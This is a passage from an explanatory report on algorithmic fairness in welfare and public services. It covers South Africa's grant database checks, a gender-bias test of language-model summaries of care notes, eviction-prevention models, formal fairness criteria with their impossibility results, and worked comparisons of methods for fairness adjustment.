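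A likely reason is that a national map can separate prosperous towns from poor villages, while differences among poor villages are smaller and easier to get wrong. The two simulations also used different surveys and poverty measures, which may explain part of the drop. But when Aiken and colleagues restricted the national simulation to rural households, every method became less accurate. A map that looks accurate for a whole country may therefore be a poor guide to which villagers need help most.

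### Bank and database checks in South Africa

The dispute over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is about both people who can't get into the system and errors in its records. The grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people without an income or another grant. Its vetting matches applicants against databases rather than predicting anything, but it depends on records just as a predictive system does.

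Regulations passed in April 2022 restricted applications to an online process, and automated checks of bank accounts and government databases often decided the outcome. According to Wits University, any bank deposit could count as income, even a temporary loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. People who live on irregular work and help from relatives are likely to have such deposits. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that the checks cannot properly assess informal livelihoods without human review. Rejected applicants could appeal only online.

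The number of SRD grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. Checks also remove people who never qualified, so the fall doesn't show how many people were wrongly rejected. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups that took the government to court, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, cite a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and say that 99% of appeals fail. These are one side's figures in a lawsuit, but if the exclusion rate is roughly right, the appeals are not correcting the errors.

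In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. Judge Leonard Twala also found that the design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*. If he is right, the exclusion was partly intended, and cleaner data alone would not end it.

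The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether online applications unfairly exclude people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. They reserved judgment, and no ruling has been reported since.

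### When a language model writes the record

Care services in the United States and the United Kingdom have begun to use language models to write or condense social workers' notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether a language model's summary changes when only the person's gender changes. The test used social workers' assessments of the needs of 617 older people, written for a London council. Each assessment had a male and a female version that otherwise matched.

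Four models summarised every pair at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, while BART and T5 dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, and the older models showed some. Gemma showed the largest differences, using words for physical health about 5% more often for men than for women (15,065 times against 14,391) and words for mental health about 8% more often.

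Some individual words differed far more. Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often to describe their medical histories, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications." The model mostly left out women's conditions rather than inventing men's. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented mentions across all four models.

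A care manager reads one person's summary at a time, and an average difference of 5% does not show how much a single summary may leave out. In another pair, the man's summary reported a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the woman's referred only to her situation and healthcare needs. A manager who read her summary could reasonably treat her case as less urgent. Rickman did not measure whether this happens, since no one made care decisions from the summaries. A manager who meets the person may also notice what is missing.

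The study was also limited to notes from one council, all under about 500 words, much shorter than a full case file. It left out cases involving domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation. Llama 3 also tidied the notes and created the gender-swapped versions, which might conceivably have made them easier for Llama 3 to summarise consistently. The models tested were small and are now two years old, so the results are weak evidence of how a model bought by a council today would perform. The test is easy to repeat on a newer model because the code is public.

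### Finding tenants who never applied

Administrative data can also identify people whom the usual process misses. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, tenants with an eviction notice can call a helpline to ask for rental aid, but those who don't know about the helpline get none. Eligible callers join a first-come, first-served waiting list, and many lose their homes before their turn arrives.

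*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, developed with the county, that starts from court records instead. At each prediction date it scores everyone with a recent eviction filing who is not already homeless, whether or not they have asked for help. It uses about 7,000 inputs from county and state records to predict who will use homelessness services in the next 12 months. The cutoff is the 100 highest scores, which is the number of people the county can help each month.

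About 75 people in each group of tenants became homeless within a year, and around 50 of them had not applied for aid. The model found 28% of these non-applicants, compared with 23% for ranking tenants by how recently they had been homeless and 4% for random choice. Most of the gain therefore came from applying this simple rule to the court list, and machine learning added five percentage points. The model's precision was 20%, compared with 15% for the simple rule and 3% for an approximation of the waiting list.

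The researchers also ran the model on live data without acting on the results. Of the 100 tenants it listed in September 2022, 22 used homelessness services over the following year, and 17 of those 22 had neither sought nor received rental aid.

The model was still better at identifying people already known to the county. Its recall was 55% for tenants who had been homeless before but only 4% for those who became homeless for the first time, although each group made up about half of the people who lost their homes. Under the existing process, by contrast, more than 80% of aid recipients in one group of tenants that Vajiac and colleagues examined had never been homeless. Replacing the helpline with the model would therefore shift money away from people facing homelessness for the first time. Using both makes more sense, though with a fixed budget, aid given through one would still leave less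 for the other.

In the two best models, recall was 14% and 34% higher for Black tenants than for white tenants. The researchers wanted a difference in this direction because Black people made up 14% of the county's population but 60% of the tenants who became homeless. Recall was 10–13% lower for women than for men, and the researchers left that gap for the county to consider.

The records can also count people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas as housed, because they may never use homelessness services. This matters less in Allegheny County than in warmer places, because 83% of the homeless people counted there on one recent day were in shelters. Tenants whose landlords force them out without going to court don't appear on the list. J-PAL's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Eviction Prevention for Low-Income Tenants* describes a separate US project that plans to survey 1,111 at-risk households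 about evictions both in and outside court.

Past rental aid also distorts the training data, as past coaching did in the earlier example of single parents looking for work. In the live test, 12 of the 100 listed tenants received aid through the usual route, and 8 of them did not go on to use homelessness services. Some of those 8 may have been correctly identified as at risk but avoided homelessness because of the aid.

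Los Angeles County runs a similar outreach programme. Of the 90,000 people its researchers started with, 7% became homeless within 18 months, according to PBS SoCal's *Los Angeles County Is Testing AI's Ability to Prevent Homelessness*. Among the 10,000 whom the algorithm rated as highest risk, 24% did. The county randomises how much money clients receive, and results are due in 2026, according to NACo, the national association of US counties. That experiment can show whether an extra $2,000 helps, but not whether contacting people who never asked for help prevents homelessness.

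Allegheny County's planned randomised trial was meant to address that question more directly. It would compare tenants chosen by the model with those chosen by the existing process, and tenants who received aid with those who did not. But a control group would require refusing aid to eligible people. Vajiac and colleagues suggested forming the group from people who happened to call when funds had run out, and were still discussing the design with the county when they published.

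The county has since piloted the model. Officials describe the pilot in *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, an article in the Harvard publication Data-Smart City Solutions. Child welfare workers and others who already know a family can tell the family about the aid. Officials say many recipients are still housed, and they suspect that the people at highest risk, many of them in mental health crises, need more than money. The article reports no trial results, and without a comparison group, the pilot can't show how many recipients would have kept their homes anyway.

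## Statistical criteria of fairness and why they conflict

The audits described so far compared groups by share of places in Togo, by recall in Allegheny County, and by illness at equal scores in the hospital study. Each comparison corresponds to a formal criterion of fairness, and a system can satisfy one while failing another. If need is more common in one group than another, no realistic system can satisfy all of them.

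### Six criteria and the complaints behind them

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y = 1 means that the person is in need, D = 1 means that the agency selects them, and R is their score, where a high score means high predicted need. Statistical parity requires the agency to select the same share of each group:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

If demographic parity fails, a refused applicant can complain that people from her group had a smaller chance of a place than people from another group. Anyone can check this from the agency's list of decisions, without knowing who was in need. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) mention a looser version, linked to an "80% rule" in the legal literature, under which the lower selection rate must be at least four-fifths of the higher one.

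Hardt and colleagues see two flaws in statistical parity. An agency could choose carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, and still select the same share of both. And when need is more common in one group, the criterion rules out even a model that finds everyone in need and nobody else. They proposed equal opportunity instead, which requires recall to be the same in each group:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

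If this fails, an applicant who was in need can complain that people in need from another group were more likely to get help. (The original examples include lending, where Y = 1 means that a borrower repays. In public services, need takes that place.)

Equalised odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, adds a second condition, which is that false positive rates are also equal:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

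If only this second condition fails, a refused applicant has a rather weak complaint. She didn't need the place, but people from another group who also didn't need one were more likely to get it. The complaint is much stronger when people are selected for investigation, and then it comes from those selected.

Equal precision requires that the people selected turn out to be in need equally often in every group:

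Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal precision across groups predictive parity. If precision is lower in another group, a refused applicant can complain that the agency gave places to that group on weaker grounds.

Calibration within groups concerns the scores rather than the decisions. For every group g and every score r,

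Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r

If this fails, a refused applicant may be able to complain that her score understated her need, as the scores of Black patients did in the hospital study. Leaving group membership out of a model can cause the same problem. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes screening. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. With a cutoff of 1.5% predicted risk, Asian patients are in effect screened only once their actual risk reaches 3%, while white patients are screened at 1%.

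Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision. If the cutoff is 50%, and most people above it score 90% in one group and 55% in the other, precision will differ even though every score is right. Calibration is also easy to achieve with crude scores. In an earlier version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that scores loan applicants by zip code alone. If black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns down creditworthy people because they live in high-risk areas. An employment service that relies heavily on area statistics, as Sweden's did, can likewise overlook a jobseeker with poor prospects who lives in a prosperous district.

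These five criteria all compare groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compares pairs of people. It needs a measure of distance, d(x, y), that runs from 0 for two people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for two who are completely different. If M(x) is person x's chance of selection, then for every pair

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

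If similar applicants don't have similar chances of selection, a refused applicant can complain that somebody in almost the same position got a place. Any strict cutoff gives grounds for this complaint. Suppose the distance between two people is the difference in their predicted risk, and the cutoff is 30%. Applicants at 29% and 31% are only 0.02 apart, but their chances of selection are 0 and 1. To give them similar chances, the agency would have to run a lottery in which the odds of selection rise gradually with risk.

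Dwork and colleagues' approach needs a distance measure to determine who counts as similar, and they describe justifying that measure as one of the approach's most challenging parts. They expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision.

Public finance has older versions of these ideas, which economists use to judge taxes and benefits. Horizontal equity means treating people in the same position alike. Vertical equity means treating people in different positions suitably differently, for example by giving more to those with less. Individual fairness is close to horizontal equity, applied to pairs of people. Equal opportunity is a looser version for groups, since it requires only that people in need do equally well on average in each group.

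None of the six criteria guarantees vertical equity. A lottery open to everyone satisfies individual fairness, statistical parity and equalised odds, but it gives a person in desperate need the same chance as someone who needs nothing. Because Y is only yes or no, recall counts a jobseeker who will be out of work for thirteen months the same as one who will be out of work for three years.

### Two groups of 500

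Suppose 1,000 people apply for 300 training places. Half the applicants belong to group A, where 40% are in need, and half to group B, where 20% are. The agency's model has a precision of 60% and a recall of 60% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| In need | 200 | 100 |
| Selected | 200 | 100 |
| Selected and in need | 120 | 60 |
| Selected but not in need | 80 | 40 |
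| Selection rate | 40% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 10% |

This system satisfies equal opportunity and equal precision but fails statistical parity and, because the false positive rates differ, equalised odds. People in group B can object that they are half as likely to get a place. People in group A can also object, because 26.7% of those refused in their group were in need (80 of 300), compared with 10% in group B (40 of 400).

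Now suppose the agency has to select the same share of each group, so it takes 150 people from each. Assume for simplicity that precision stays at 60% in both. The agency then reaches 90 people in need in each group, which is 45% of those in need in group A and 90% in group B. Recall was equal before the change, but now a person in need is twice as likely to get a place if they belong to group B.

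The assumption probably overstates recall in group B. To fill 50 more places there, the agency has to accept people with lower scores than those it already selects. If scores are unrelated to need among the refused members of group B, only 10% of the extra 50 will be in need. Recall in group B would then be 65%, and the programme would reach 155 people in need instead of 180.

The problem would remain even with a perfect model, which would give the 300 places to the 300 people in need, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. To equalize selection rates, the agency would have to turn away 50 people in need from group A and give their places to 50 people from group B who didn't need them.

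### One equation behind the conflict

The gap in false positive rates follows from the other numbers in the table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The group has pN people in need, and the agency selects recall × pN of them. For each of these correct choices it also makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, so the number of people wrongly selected is

recall × pN × (1 − precision)/precision

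Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who are not in need gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × recall

For group A this is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 26.7%. For group B the first factor is 0.25 instead of 0.667, and the result is 10%.

Chouldechova used this equation to prove that if two groups have different base rates and a model is equally precise in both, its recall and false positive rate can't both be equal across the groups. The exceptions are a model that never selects anyone wrongly, which makes the middle factor zero, and one that never selects anyone in need.

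An agency can choose which measure differs between the groups, but at least one must. If another model kept recall at 60% in both groups, filled the same 300 places and had equal false positive rates, those rates would have to be 17.1%. Precision would then be 70% in group A and 47% in group B, so a larger share of group B's places would go to people flagged in error.

The result helped explain the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, where journalists had found a false positive rate nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida and found that both sides were right about the numbers. The reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, the equation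 implies that equal precision and recall would produce a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Recall was also higher for black defendants, which widened the gap.

Chouldechova also showed that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between the groups by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If selection in the two-group example meant a 30-day suspension of benefits rather than a training place, people in group A whose claims were correct would lose an average of five more days of payment than their counterparts in group B.

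Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People in need have the same average score in both groups.
- People not in need have the same average score in both groups.

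All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, meaning that everyone in need scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The second and third conditions are versions of equalised odds for scores.

The two groups of 500 are enough to show why. Let y be the average score of people in need and x the average score of everyone else, and assume that both are the same in each group. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in need, just as 100 people with a score of 30% include 30 who are. So for groups A and B,

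300x + 200y = 200

400x + 100y = 100

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had the same base rate, both equations would describe the same line and have many solutions.

The same reasoning shows that calibration conflicts with a version of statistical parity that requires equal average scores. Calibrated scores average 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B, because those are the base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the proof applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms, because it doesn't depend on how the scores were produced. An agency that goes back to caseworkers' ratings therefore faces the same conflict.

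*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) reports similar conflicts between criteria that compare how much people benefit from a service. It found that criteria that scale the benefits differently can't all hold at once.

### What the impossibility results leave open

Both theorems concern exact equality on several criteria at once, and they don't show that improving one criterion must worsen another. If the agency's model improved until precision and recall were 80% in both groups, false positive rates would fall to 13.3% in group A and 5% in group B. The gap would halve, from 16.7 percentage points to 8.3, and equal opportunity and equal precision would still hold. Switching to equal selection rates, with precision fixed at 60%, would narrow the gap in false positive rates to five points (20% and 15%) but open a large gap in recall.

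Agencies may also accept small differences between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable depending on the setting. They calculated which combinations of error rates are possible within such margins and tested this on five real datasets. When the margin was small and base rates differed moderately, they found many possible models that came close to equality on recall, false positive rate and precision together.

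Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can approximately satisfy their three fairness conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues' findings, because the theorem shows only that base rates must be closer to equal, or prediction closer to perfect, as the allowed margin shrinks towards zero. It doesn't rule out useful models at the margins an agency might tolerate.

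Bell and colleagues found that a near-equal model can be easier to find when there are fewer places. This may be because recall is a factor in the equation and is low when places are scarce. If the agency had 100 places instead of 300, and precision stayed at 60%, recall would be 20% in both groups. False positive rates would be 8.9% and 3.3%, less than six percentage points apart. But people in group A who aren't in need would still be 2.7 times as likely to be selected as those in group B. This disparity hardly matters for a training course but would matter a great deal for fraud checks, so an agency should look at the ratio between the rates as well as the difference.

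When gaps remain, somebody has to decide which one matters most, as Amsterdam did for a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The theorems don't determine that choice. When a programme rations help, equal opportunity is the best justified of the group criteria because it concerns the people the programme exists to serve, but any fault in the target variable also affects it.

### Whether unequal error rates show unequal treatment

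Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that most of the criteria are poor measures of fairness, so the conflict between them is not a tragic choice between good things. In their view, fairness depends on whether everyone faces the same standard, and that depends on what happens at the cutoff. Error rates average over everyone on either side of the cutoff, including people far from it, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

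Recall can also differ between groups, even when scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same cutoff. Suppose a model gives each applicant an accurate score of either 60% or 10%. In group A, 300 people score 60%, and in group B only 100 do, which produces the same base rates as before. An agency with 400 places selects everyone who scores 60%. Recall is then 90% in group A (180 of 200) and 60% in group B (60 of 100), because a larger share of the people in need in group B resembled people who were not in need and so received the low score.

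Forcing the rates to match can then hurt both groups. In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. With a cutoff of 1.5% risk, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a test they needed, and some white Americans would have one that wasn't worth the trouble. The paper also proves that for almost all possible distributions of risk, the best cutoff for patients violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates.

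A group's false positive rate can also fall because predictions about the group get worse. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately worsened predictions for black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rate for black defendants fell because fewer of them received high scores. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the model could barely tell who would reoffend. Given one black defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 57% of the time, down from 76%. Guessing would achieve 50%. Hardt and colleagues had argued that requiring equal error rates would encourage developers to collect better data on groups the model serves badly. The experiment shows that developers can equalize at least false positive rates by using worse data instead.

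These are strong arguments against equalising error rates automatically, but they apply less well to scarce public services. Doctors can screen everyone above the cutoff, so moving it away from its best level harms patients without helping anyone else. But when a training programme is full, equalising recall or selection rates takes places from some people and gives them to others, which a public body could have good reasons to do. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that policymakers with limited resources may decide to prioritise certain groups.

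They still object to using a formal criterion to do it. In the two-group example, group A has twice as much need. If it is also the disadvantaged group, statistical parity would take 50 places away from the people it was supposed to protect. The 2023 version of the paper makes a similar argument about college admissions, where places are limited. It proves that several popular criteria almost always lead to policies that another policy could beat on both diversity and academic preparation. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that an institution should decide what outcomes it wants and design for those directly. This is probably right when officials can agree on the outcomes, but when they can't, a simple rule that outsiders can check may be worth using even if it leads to somewhat worse outcomes.

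The argument for a single cutoff also assumes that the scores measure risk or need accurately for everyone, which the hospital's cost scores did not. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn about faulty targets and models that ignore useful information. In the example with scores of 60% and 10%, the recall gap might reflect only a difference in base rates, or it might mean that the agency never recorded the facts that would have identified 40 people in need in group B. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the agency has to investigate the cause before it decides whether to change the model, collect better data or leave the gap alone.

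### What the state owes each person

Narayanan (2025), who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, now argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the field focuses on too narrow a question. Fairness criteria compare people with one another, but people can have complaints that don't depend on how anyone else fared. Even if the journalists who examined COMPAS had found no racial gap, detaining people for crimes they might commit would still be open to the objection that it fails to respect them as responsible agents.

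A system can meet several fairness criteria without predicting anything well. An agency that refuses every applicant has equal selection rates, recall and false positive rates across groups, because they are all zero. An agency that chooses applicants at random also has equal rates across groups, on average. According to Narayanan, bias audits of hiring software have a similar weakness. Vendors advertise that their products have passed these audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products can predict who will do a job well.

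In welfare, Narayanan is most concerned about the lack of procedural protections. Agencies have used automated systems to accuse people of fraud, often using flawed data and without a chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system brought down the government in 2021. A fairness audit might have found a disparity in that system, but removing it would not have given anyone a hearing. Narayanan says reformers have found it much harder to secure a meaningful appeals process than to get statistical gaps fixed, partly because appeals require staff, which reduces the savings from automation.

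Narayanan also argues that scholars can't settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable, because they could produce a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He thinks the decision belongs in democratic politics, and that a good philosophical argument won't keep a criterion in use if the public rejects it.

Much of this is persuasive, but comparing groups can expose failures that no individual could detect. A patient in the hospital study could not have learned from her own file that the score understated her illness. Narayanan accepts that public scrutiny has led to some such corrections, including changes to a UK police risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan concludes that fairness metrics are "at best diagnostics" and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

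*Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, separates reasons to object to differences between groups from reasons an individual might object to the decision scheme itself. Both kinds of objection can hold at once, and which matters more depends largely on whether the service is rationed. Someone refused a rationed place can demand an explanation and a model that works, but any further claim she has is mostly about how she was treated compared with other applicants, and the group criteria capture part of that.

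A system that decides who receives an entitlement can satisfy equal opportunity and still wrongly exclude many people. Groups suing South Africa's government say that 33% of the people entitled to the Social Relief of Distress grant are wrongly excluded. Suppose they are right, and the rate is the same for men and women, and in every province and ethnic group. The system would then satisfy equal opportunity on all those comparisons, but a third of the people entitled to the grant still wouldn't get it.

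## Adjusting a model for fairness and what it costs in accuracy

An agency that has chosen a fairness criterion can try to make its model meet it by changing the inputs or training records, what the model optimises during training, or how the agency turns scores into decisions. Researchers who study these methods often assume that they make a model noticeably less accurate. The evidence from public services is mixed, mainly because the studies start from different models and measure different kinds of fairness.

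### Changes before and during training

The simplest step is to drop protected traits, such as sex or ethnicity, from the inputs. Two people whose records are otherwise identical then get the same score. But this doesn't guarantee that the scores meet any of the group criteria, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Suppose 450 of the 500 people in group A live in the north of a city, and 400 of the 500 in group B live in the south. Someone could then guess a person's group correctly 85% of the time knowing only which part of the city they live in.

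*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model does not use race but learns that customers of certain shops and banks, or residents of certain areas, default more often. Those details are predictive partly because of segregation and unequal wealth. An agency could drop such details as well as race, but a postcode or a gap in employment may also carry real information about need.

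Reweighting keeps the inputs and changes how much each past record counts in training. A record from group g with outcome y gets the weight

w(g, y) = Pr(G = g) × Pr(Y = y) / Pr(G = g, Y = y)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and need if need were unrelated to group, divided by the share that actually do. In the earlier example of two groups of 500, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are in need. People in need therefore get a weight of 0.75 in group A and 1.5 in group B, while people not in need get about 1.17 and 0.875. In the weighted data, 30% of each group is in need, so a model trained on them moves towards statistical parity.

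Amsterdam used reweighting on a model for checking welfare applications. The method makes sense if the recorded difference between groups comes from how the data were collected, such as inspecting one district more than another. If one group really has twice as much need as another, the model will understate that need. Learned fair representations, a related method that also aims at statistical parity, recodes people's traits into new variables that hide their group but keep as much other information as possible.

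Developers can also add a constraint to the training itself. Training normally looks for the settings θ that make the prediction error L(θ) as small as possible. Constrained training solves

minimise L(θ) subject to |gap(θ)| ≤ c

where the gap is a difference between the groups and c is the largest difference the developer will accept. Depending on which gap the developer chooses, the constraint can aim at statistical parity or equal opportunity.

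Rodolfa and colleagues found that adding a fairness constraint to a model may not make selection fairer when places are limited. A typical constraint balances the groups at the model's own cutoff, but an agency with 500 places takes the 500 people with the highest scores, wherever that cutoff falls. In the Kansas mental health programme, the top 500 from a constrained model were no better balanced on recall than the top 500 from an ordinary one.

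### Separate cutoffs and reserved places

The remaining methods leave the model alone and change the decision rule. Suppose an agency has 300 training places for 1,000 jobseekers, and its scores are calibrated in both groups:

| Predicted risk | People in group A | In need | People in group B | In need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 90 | 40 | 24 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| 40% | 80 | 32 | 60 | 24 |
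| 20% or less | 190 | 38 | 370 | 37 |

A single cutoff of 50% fills the places exactly, but recall is 65% in group A and 39% in group B. To equalise recall, the agency moves 40 places from group A to group B. In group A, it takes everyone at 60% or above and half of those at 50%, chosen by lottery. In group B, it takes everyone at 50% or above and 40 of the 60 people at 40%. To equalise selection rates instead, it has to move 80 places.

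| | One cutoff | Equal recall | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, A and B | 230 and 70 | 190 and 110 | 150 and 150 |
| Recall, A and B | 65% and 39% | 55% and 55% | 45% and 65% |
| People in need reached | 169 | 165 | 155 |
| Precision | 56% | 55% | 52% |

Each move lowers the expected number of people in need who get a place by the difference between the score of the person who loses the place and the score of the person who gains it. The first 40 moves replace people at 50% with people at 40%, so four fewer people in need get places. The next 40 lower the number by another ten, because group B runs out of people at 40% and the agency has to accept some at 10%.

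When scores are finely graded, the first move barely reduces the number of people in need who are reached, because the two people have nearly the same risk. If m moves leave the cutoffs a distance Δ apart, and people are spread evenly over the scores in between, the program reaches about mΔ/2 fewer people in need. The loss is much larger when scores drop steeply. In the earlier example with 400 places, where everyone scored either 60% or 10%, each move would reduce the expected number reached by 0.5. Equal recall of 67.5% would lower the number reached by about 38, from 240.

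Separate cutoffs don't change the scores, so they remain calibrated. But the false positive rates in the equal-recall column are still 27% and 14%. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method that equalises these rates as well, but it may require deciding some cases by lottery.

Fairness adjustments can also be made between groups that are not protected, such as residents of urban and rural areas. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) tests separate cutoffs for the two kinds of area, set so that each receives the share of aid it would have received if aid were allocated by measured wealth. The paper also includes an alternative method, which shifts the predictions in each kind of area until their average is correct.

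Reserving places for each group has nearly the same effect as setting separate cutoffs. Rodolfa and colleagues used past records to work out how many places each group needed for equal recall, then gave those places to the highest-scoring people in each group. Reserving 110 places for group B selects the same people as the separate cutoffs do. But if fewer people from group B apply next year, the reserved places would go to people with lower scores, while fixed cutoffs would give the group fewer places.

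### How the methods compare

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case* (Achterhold, Kern and colleagues, 2025) reports a side-by-side test of the Austrian jobseeker model, using records of 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna. The researchers predicted who would work for at least 90 days in the next seven months, and treated everyone else as needing support. In this sample, women found work more often than men. An ordinary logistic regression exaggerated the difference, so it would often have denied support to women who needed it.

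| Method | Accuracy | Women's shortfall in selection for support | Women's shortfall in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 69% | 30 points | 23 points |
| Reweighting | 66% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Fair representations | 64% | 9 points | 6 points |
| Constraint during training | 66% | 12 points | 0 points |
| Separate cutoffs | 65% | 3 points | 3 points |

Every method removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by three to five points. But the test set held only about 200 people, so three points is six people, and the ranking of the methods could easily change in another sample. The unadjusted model already misclassified almost a third of the jobseekers.

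Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran a far larger comparison, training 11,000 models on six datasets. The datasets came mostly from US census surveys, with tasks such as predicting income and health insurance coverage. Earlier comparisons had often given the newer methods a better underlying model or held them to a looser version of equality. To remove the first advantage, Cruz and Hardt reset each fairness-adjusted model's cutoffs for accuracy alone, which showed how good the model's scores were.

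The researchers then gave the most accurate model a separate cutoff for each group. At every level of inequality in error rates, it was at least as accurate as every other model they tested. An agency that wants equal error rates should therefore probably build the most accurate model it can and adjust the cutoffs afterwards. The result covers only equalised odds and tabular data, and separate cutoffs work only if the agency knows each person's group when it decides.

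### Three findings on cost

Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, found a trade-off between accuracy and equity in the Flemish comparison mentioned earlier, where the new model was more accurate than a simple rule but also more unequal. They followed 288,765 people who registered as jobseekers in 2016 and checked who found at least 28 days' work within six months. Three rules each flagged 33.8% of them as high risk: a random draw, a rule that flagged everyone with low skills, and the service's new model. Struyven (2020), in *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence*, gives the results:

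| | Random | Low-skilled | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified, Belgian origin | 51.5% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Correctly classified, foreign origin | 45.8% | 51.5% | 66.0% |
| False positive rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False positive rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |

Among jobseekers who went on to find work, the model was 2.6 times as likely to flag those of foreign origin as those of Belgian origin. Under the low-skill rule, the ratio was 1.85. The model wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups than the rule did, but the ratio was higher because the rate fell by a larger proportion for people of Belgian origin.

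Much of the gap comes from base rates. The random rule's accuracy implies that about 63% of jobseekers of foreign origin did not find work in time, compared with about 45% of those of Belgian origin. With those base rates, a model with equal precision and recall for both groups would still have a false positive ratio of about 2. The same figures imply that the Flemish model's recall was about 69% for jobseekers of foreign origin and 42% for those of Belgian origin. If being flagged brings useful help, the model served jobseekers of Belgian origin worse. Desiere and Struyven's conclusion therefore depends on treating a flag as a burden.

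The study didn't test correcting the model itself. It varied a single cutoff applied to everyone, and Struyven notes that a different cutoff would make the model more accurate than the low-skill rule and no more unequal.

Rodolfa and colleagues did correct their models, and the cost was close to zero. They set separate cutoffs to equalise recall in four tasks:

| Task | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
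|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San José | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for pupils, El Salvador | 25% | 10,000 | Over-age pupils and others |
| Help for school fundraising appeals, US | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

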